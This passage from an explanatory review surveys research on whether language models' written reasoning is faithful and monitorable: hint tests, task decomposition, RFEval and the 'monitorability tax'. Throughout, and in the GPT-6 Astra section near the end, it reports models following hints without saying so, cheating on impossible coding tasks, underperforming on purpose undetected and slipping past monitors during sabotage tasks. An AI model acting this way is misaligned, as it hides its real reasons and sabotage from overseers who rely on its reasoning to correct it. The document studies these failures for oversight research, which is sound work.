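Most of the missing reasoning was the model checking its answer. On an easier set of mathematics problems, Qwen3 32B reached its first candidate answer slightly sooner with the plays in context (698 tokens) than with the problem alone (797 tokens), but it wrote 36% less after that point. The researchers also removed the last 64 tokens from finished reasoning and let the model continue. It stopped within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with the problem alone and 46% after 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text.

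In another test, they took reasoning written with the plays in context, added an instruction to check everything again, and let the model continue with or without the plays. Gemma 4's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays and 71.8% without them. Qwen3.5 improved less, from 67.8% to 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% without them. Removing the plays therefore helped even when the earlier reasoning had been written with them in context.

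One observation by Rodionov and colleagues is relevant to faithfulness, although they did not test it. Qwen3 32B's reasoning rarely mentioned the plays, and only to dismiss them, for example after briefly considering whether a mathematics problem came from *Coriolanus*. A reader of the reasoning would not learn that the plays had made the model check its work less. The plays resemble the unmentioned influences in the hint tests, except that they do not favour any particular answer.

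### Which tasks benefit from splitting

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Select-Then-Decompose*, compared ways of splitting tasks on one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In the method with the highest average score, the model first plans a set of subtasks and notes which ones depend on others, then carries them out in separate calls. This took about four calls per task:

| Task | Chain-of-thought score | Planned subtasks score | Chain-of-thought tokens | Planned subtasks tokens |
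|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | 93.5 | 90.8 | 396 | 1,943 |
| Competition mathematics | 50.1 | 48.0 | 890 | 4,330 |
| Writing short programs | 86.2 | 84.3 | 725 | 3,857 |
| Story with 5 trivia answers | 49.6 | 64.3 | 591 | 3,432 |
| Story with 10 trivia answers | 51.3 | 63.9 | 816 | 6,596 |
| HotpotQA | 63.2 | 65.2 | 1,467 | 6,600 |

Splitting helped most when the model had to write a story that included the answers to 5 or 10 trivia questions. Each question makes sense without the others, so the model can answer them separately before writing the story. In mathematics, each step usually depends on the one before, and chain-of-thought did slightly better than splitting at about a fifth of the cost. A simpler version of splitting, in which the model carries out its plan strictly in order, scored 52.1 on competition mathematics but used almost 12 times as many tokens as chain-of-thought.

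The gain on HotpotQA is less certain. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so a lead of 2 points could easily be due to chance. This version of HotpotQA also included the reference texts, while the model in the 2023 experiment had to answer from memory.

Every call in these methods includes the original question, so the results show the effect of separating the calls, not of hiding the question. Bu and colleagues call such calls re-grounded. The gain on the stories therefore doesn't show that factored decomposition would do equally well, although accuracy on a trivia question should drop little when it is asked alone.

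A developer also doesn't have to use separate calls on every question. In Liu and colleagues' own method, the model first picks a procedure to suit the task, then rates its confidence in the answer and tries another procedure if the rating is below 0.7. On HotpotQA, this method scored 65.3 with 1,640 tokens. Always planning subtasks scored about the same but used four times as many tokens. Across all the tasks, about 85% of the final answers came from procedures that use a single call.

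### When isolation helps

Isolated calls do best when a short text contains everything the next step needs, such as a position in the Towers of Hanoi, a running total or a trivia question. A list of numbers from a word problem is not enough if it leaves out how the numbers are related. For example, Gemma 3 12B gained accuracy when Sinha and colleagues removed old turns from its context, but lost 40.5 points in Bu and colleagues' pipeline when the later calls did not include the problem.

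Long tasks also gain much more from a clean context than short ones. Suppose clutter lowers accuracy from 99.9% to 99.5% per step. The chance of success then falls from 99.8% to 99.0% over two steps, but from 82% to 37% over 200 steps. Long tasks also need more reliable handovers between steps. If 2% of handovers lost something essential, a 200-step task would succeed less than 2% of the time. A fixed template is safer for these tasks than letting the model decide what to pass on.

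Isolation had little room to improve accuracy on the four question sets in the 2023 experiment. Most questions needed only a few subquestions, so errors had little chance to build up, and the context held no long history or unrelated text. The model also had to write each subquestion itself, and sometimes left out a name or detail that the isolated call needed. No step took a vote among several answers to the same subquestion, since the best-of-5 sampling used a preference model instead.

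In the same experiment, factored decomposition went from the least accurate of the three procedures to the most accurate when the user suggested a wrong answer. The original question then contained a suggestion worth hiding from the isolated calls.

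## Whether the trade-off persists with stronger models

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested one model on four sets of questions, and when they announced the paper, they wrote that they had "very low confidence" in the loss of accuracy as a general finding. They thought further training, especially in answering questions by decomposition, might change the trade-off. They also noted that a model without training on human feedback might ignore its reasoning more or less often than theirs did, which would change how much decomposition could help. If the loss of accuracy turned out to be large, they suggested using decomposition only where a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe.

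Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the three-way comparison on a later model. But later work bears on how faithful free-form reasoning is in stronger models, how much accuracy models lose when they answer subquestions in isolation, and whether a method that uses less compute gives overseers the same benefit.

### Larger models relied less on written reasoning

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues measured how often Anthropic models of different sizes, up to 175 billion parameters, changed their answers when they reasoned first. On seven of eight question sets, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. Models below 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, probably because they could not use it well.

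The researchers then used addition problems, because they could control the difficulty exactly. Each problem had 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits. On every version, larger models changed their answers less often, and a given model changed its answers less often on easier sums. How much a model relied on its reasoning therefore depended on how hard the task was for that model. (Bentham and colleagues later found that this measure mostly tracks accuracy, so it cannot show that the larger models' reasoning was misleading.)

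In the comments on the announcement, readers and authors disagreed about what this meant for oversight. The paper suggested choosing a smaller model when faithful reasoning matters. One reader objected that almost everyone will use the best model available, and that the largest models are also the most likely to be dangerous if they deceive people. Written reasoning would then become less useful for catching deception as the need to catch it grew.

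Some replies defended the suggestion, arguing that an overseer can test how faithful a model's reasoning is on a task and use a smaller model for high-stakes work if the larger one fails. People also tend to give models tasks near the limit of their abilities, where the models still need to write out their reasoning. A deceptive plan might take more steps than the task itself, making it more likely to appear in the text. One co-author was less hopeful. He thought the results showed less evidence of faithfulness in larger models, not clear evidence of unfaithfulness, but he still found them discouraging for using ordinary chain-of-thought for oversight.

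### Reasoning models mention hints more often

The 2023 experiments used ordinary models, which reason when prompted. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers. They added a cue to exam questions from MMLU, such as a Stanford professor's opinion that the answer is D, and kept the cases where the model switched to the cued answer. A judge model decided whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence. To count, the response had to suggest that the model would have answered differently without the cue, not just repeat the cue's text.

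These are the percentages of switched answers in which the reasoning acknowledged the cue:

| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| Black square beside the answer | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| Long argument for an answer | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| Answer inserted as the model's own | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

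DeepSeek's ordinary model acknowledged the professor's influence 7% of the time, compared with 59% for its reasoning model. But when the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no model of either type acknowledged that this had changed its answer. The rates may be slightly too low, because models also switched answers for unrelated reasons 1% to 5% of the time, when there was no influence to acknowledge.

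Chua and Evans attribute the difference to the reward models that developers often use to score an ordinary model's reasoning along with its answer. As an indirect test, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o score pairs of responses that followed the same cue. It gave higher scores to the responses that did not mention the cue.

If that explanation is right, the human feedback and best-of-5 sampling in the 2023 experiment both discouraged the model from mentioning hints. A reasoning model would probably mention them more often, so a drop in accuracy would no longer be a fair measure of unfaithfulness.

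### How large the remaining gap is

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a larger test of 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 exam and graduate-level science questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. Among the answers that switched to follow one of the five written hints, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation (*R*² = 0.07). Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and OLMo 3.1, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

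How often models acknowledged a hint also varied with the kind of hint. They acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9%, and a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation 35.5%. Isolated calls would keep out such opinions and claims, so isolation should help against the hints that models acknowledged least.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. The 53.9% comes from a judge model that checked whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. Young's other method first searched the reasoning for phrases about the hint, and used three judge models only when it found none. That method gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor's opinion.

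The choice changes how much unfaithfulness is left for decomposition to remove:

> silent influence = share of answers that follow the hint × share of those that don't acknowledge it

The professor's opinion changed about 34% of answers. Silent influence therefore affected about 16% of all answers (0.34 × 0.461) under the stricter judge and about 1% (0.34 × 0.027) under the other method. Radhakrishnan and colleagues checked only whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, which is closer to the second method. By that standard, isolation has little left to improve in most of these models for this hint, but the gap is still large by the stricter one.

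Results for a single model vary almost as much. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, compared with 39% in an earlier Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge's standard was broader, and the model may have changed between the studies.

Overseers also need to see the reasoning, because anyone who sees only the final response would miss most of the improvement. Young used a rough keyword search and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final responses. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%.

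### A harder test, and the effect of reinforcement learning

Hint tests check only whether a model mentions an influence. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested whether a model's answer follows from its reasoning. The researchers placed a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the reasoning and let the model continue. This is close to the 2023 corruption test, but they also checked whether each part of the output supported the same answer. They used 7,186 problems from seven kinds of task, including mathematics, code and law.

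A model passes on a problem if it meets three conditions:

- Without the inserted argument, its reasoning, explanation and answer agree, or it explains any change of position.
- With the inserted argument, the same is true, so a model that rejects the argument has to identify what is wrong with it.
- The inserted argument changes the position taken in the reasoning or the answer.

Scoring covered only problems where the inserted argument contradicted the model's original reasoning. Across 12 open reasoning models, 49.7% of cases failed. Most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion, such as a model dropping the flawed argument and giving another answer without explaining why. Mathematics and code had the lowest pass rates, at 28% and 24%, while legal questions had the highest, at 70%.

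By the published definition, a model fails the third condition if it openly refutes the inserted argument and returns to its original answer, because neither position has changed. Yet such a model has shown the reader exactly what it did. This makes the 49.7% a poor estimate of how often reasoning misleads a reader, although failures of this condition were less common than inconsistency. The 2023 corruption test had the same problem with repaired mistakes.

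The same model can also rank very differently on RFEval and the hint tests. gpt-oss-120b had the second-highest acknowledgement rate of 12 models in Young's test (84.9%) but the second-lowest pass rate of 12 in RFEval (27.5%). CoT decomposition had similarly mixed results in 2023, doing well on tests with planted mistakes and badly on tests with a user's suggestion. A stronger model may therefore improve on one kind of test but not the other.

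Han and colleagues also compared versions of the same model at different stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, left the pass rate roughly unchanged or slightly lower. Adding reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers then lowered it from 60.1% to 46.3% for Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning stage barely changed MiMo-7B's pass rate, from 59.3% for the base model to 58.7%, so the loss may depend on combining the two methods.

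This seems to conflict with the results of Chua and Evans, whose reasoning models were also trained with reinforcement learning. But a reward for correct answers can encourage a model to discuss everything in the prompt, including a hint, without encouraging it to explain each change in its answer.

More capable models were not consistently more or less faithful in RFEval. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between accuracy and the pass rate, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.31. Moving from the smaller to the larger model raised the pass rate from 42% to 73% for Qwen3 but lowered it from 32% to 27.5% for gpt-oss. This is some evidence that higher accuracy does not generally come with lower faithfulness, although the study compared different models rather than different ways of prompting one model.

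### Whether isolation still costs accuracy

In the newer models that Bu and colleagues tested, hiding the original problem from later calls still lowered accuracy on tasks where those calls needed details from it. Separate calls can be highly accurate on long tasks with self-contained steps, as in the million-step Towers of Hanoi run.

Stronger models should at least write better subquestions. Madhwal and colleagues also had Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B write its own decompositions. After inspecting 120 of them, they concluded that models of about that size or larger could decompose questions adequately, while weaker models were less reliable. Better subquestions could prevent the accuracy losses that missing names and unclear wording caused in 2023, but not all losses, since GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost accuracy even with hand-checked subquestions.

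### Paying for readable reasoning with compute

A developer can also make the model's reasoning longer instead of restructuring it. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) measured how much this helps an automated monitor. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it followed a hint or cheated on a test, from the model's output.

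They built 13 evaluations of three kinds. Some change the prompt and test whether the monitor can tell that this affected the model. Others use mathematics or physics problems with only a few known solutions, and test whether the monitor can identify one of them in the reasoning. The rest involve behaviour that researchers can check independently. For instance, if a model's code passes the tests on an impossible programming task, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find signs of this in the reasoning.

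The basic score is:

> monitorability = share of true cases flagged × share of other cases left unflagged

A monitor that flags a random half of cases scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that flags everything scores 0, because it flags every innocent case. Unlike some common measures, the score does not change just because one model misbehaves more often than another, so researchers can use it to compare models.

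Prompt changes need an adjustment, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. If it picks that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it, the hint accounts for at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or 71%. The monitor gets full marks for the first part of the score if it flags at least that share. This avoids penalizing the monitor for not flagging answers that the hint did not cause, a problem that also affects the simpler hint tests.

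Guan and colleagues found that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Monitors that read only the reasoning also did much better than those that read only the actions and final answers. Young found no consistent link between how long models reasoned and how often they acknowledged hints, but Young compared different models, while Guan and colleagues also varied each model's reasoning effort. Longer reasoning seems to make a given model easier to monitor, even though a wordier model is not necessarily easier to monitor than another.

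In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning did little overall harm to monitorability in the two large training runs they examined. Monitorability rose early in both runs and then stayed roughly level, apart from a noticeable dip midway through the run for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. An apparent late decline in a test of deliberate underperformance was a statistical error. By then the model was hardly underperforming at all, so the score mostly reflected random variation.

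### The monitorability tax

For *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI trained a series of models whose initial training compute varied about a hundredfold. After giving them all reinforcement learning on the same problems, the researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one running at low effort and be easier to monitor, but it used more compute to answer. The paper calls this extra compute a monitorability tax.

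That summary describes the tax as extra compute in one place and as a small loss of capability in another. An invented example shows how both can be true:

| Choice | Problems solved | Compute per problem | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, low effort | 70% | 1 unit | 0.50 |
| Small model, high effort | 70% | 3 units | 0.70 |
| Large model, higher effort | 73% | 3 units | 0.60 |

Replacing the large model at low effort with the small one takes two more units of compute and leaves accuracy unchanged. If the developer instead used those two units for more reasoning from the large model, its accuracy would be 3 points higher than the small model's. The main drawback of the replacement is therefore the extra compute, and the small model is less accurate only when both models use the same amount.

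This looks like a better trade-off than factored decomposition, which in 2023 required extra model calls and lowered accuracy. The estimate is uncertain, though. The researchers trained each model only once, and one model did not fit the trend. They measured capability on mathematics, science and coding, the subjects they had trained the models on. They also ignored the extra waiting time.

Another option is to question the model after it has answered. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way, and gave the monitor the new reasoning as well as the old. This improved monitorability, especially when the model had originally reasoned little. The new reasoning helped more than the new answer alone. A developer can ask follow-up questions only in suspicious cases, which avoids spending extra compute on every question.

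### Monitoring a hint is different from keeping it out

Reasoning can be highly monitorable without being completely faithful. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies large numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The reasoning omits part of the calculation, but any monitor that can do basic arithmetic can still follow it. Faithful reasoning can also be impossible to monitor, for example if it is written in French and the monitor can't read French.

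*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate whether a person could follow another model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything needed to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly on difficult problems. These ratings do not test faithfulness, and the researchers say their method cannot replace tests of models that try to evade monitoring.

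When a user suggests a wrong answer, longer reasoning may help a monitor notice that the model followed the suggestion, but the answer is still wrong. Isolated calls can prevent some of these wrong answers. Accepting the monitorability tax provides a warning, which is enough if someone can then reject the answer or ask again, but not if the system has to act on the answer immediately.

OpenAI also found very low monitorability on Scruples, an evaluation in which a model judges whether the person in a real-life anecdote behaved badly, and researchers test whether it leans towards the user's view. Isolation might help most here, but moral judgements are hard to split into factual subquestions, so factored decomposition might not work well either.

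### New models that need less written reasoning

The encouraging results from 2025 may not last. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes got past monitors during sabotage tasks.

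Most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade monitors. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned overall than Sol, and found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. But Astra also seems to need written reasoning less. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as writing that it seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head". *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

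This weakens the 2023 reply that people will always use models on tasks hard enough to need written reasoning. They may do so, but fewer tasks are that hard if models can solve competition problems without it. Accepting the monitorability tax would also be less attractive if the smaller model, run at higher effort, could also do most of its reasoning without writing it down.

### The case for a smaller trade-off and the case against

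The trade-off could shrink with stronger models. Reasoning models acknowledge many hints that ordinary models never mentioned, so isolating the subquestions would have less unfaithfulness to remove. Better subquestions would reduce the accuracy lost by answering them separately. A developer who mainly wants to catch misbehaviour could also keep everything in one context and let the model reason for longer. On this view, the 2023 result mostly reflects a model that wrote poor subquestions and had learned to produce tidy explanations.

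However, stronger models still often fail to acknowledge the social pressure that isolation is meant to exclude, at least by the stricter standard. Isolation works whether or not a model discloses an influence, which would matter more if models became better at leaving influences out of their stated reasoning. But even strong models sometimes need the context that isolation removes, so the loss of accuracy would also remain.

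The evidence for a smaller gap is stronger for hints than for ignored reasoning. A strong enough model could also answer the original question at recomposition without using the subanswers. Isolation might then still reduce accuracy while losing much of its benefit, and better hint results for free-form reasoning would not show this.

### An experiment that could settle it

A useful rerun would give the same questions to an ordinary model and a reasoning model built on the same base, and repeat this at several model sizes. Each model would use all three procedures, plus a re-grounded version of factored decomposition to separate the effect of hiding the question from the effect of making separate calls. A free-form chain with the same total number of tokens would test whether longer reasoning is the better use of compute.

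The questions would have to be hard enough for each model to need reasoning, and some should have open-ended answers so that lucky guesses are rare. By Wang's rule, with about 2,500 questions and 50% accuracy, a 2-point difference between procedures would be roughly two standard errors. Each procedure would also need an unaltered repeat as a control.

The researchers would then add a user's wrong suggestion and measure how often it influences the answer without being acknowledged, using both a loose and a strict standard for acknowledgement. With a reasoning model, they would have to read the reasoning inside every call, including recomposition, where the suggestion is back in context. They would also cut and corrupt the subanswers to check whether the final answer still depends on them.

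If factored decomposition still showed less silent influence and depended more on its subanswers, but was less accurate without a hint, the trade-off would persist. If free-form reasoning matched it on both faithfulness tests and remained more accurate, there would be little reason to isolate the subquestions. If factored decomposition remained more faithful and became equally accurate, it would be the method Radhakrishnan and colleagues hoped further training would produce.
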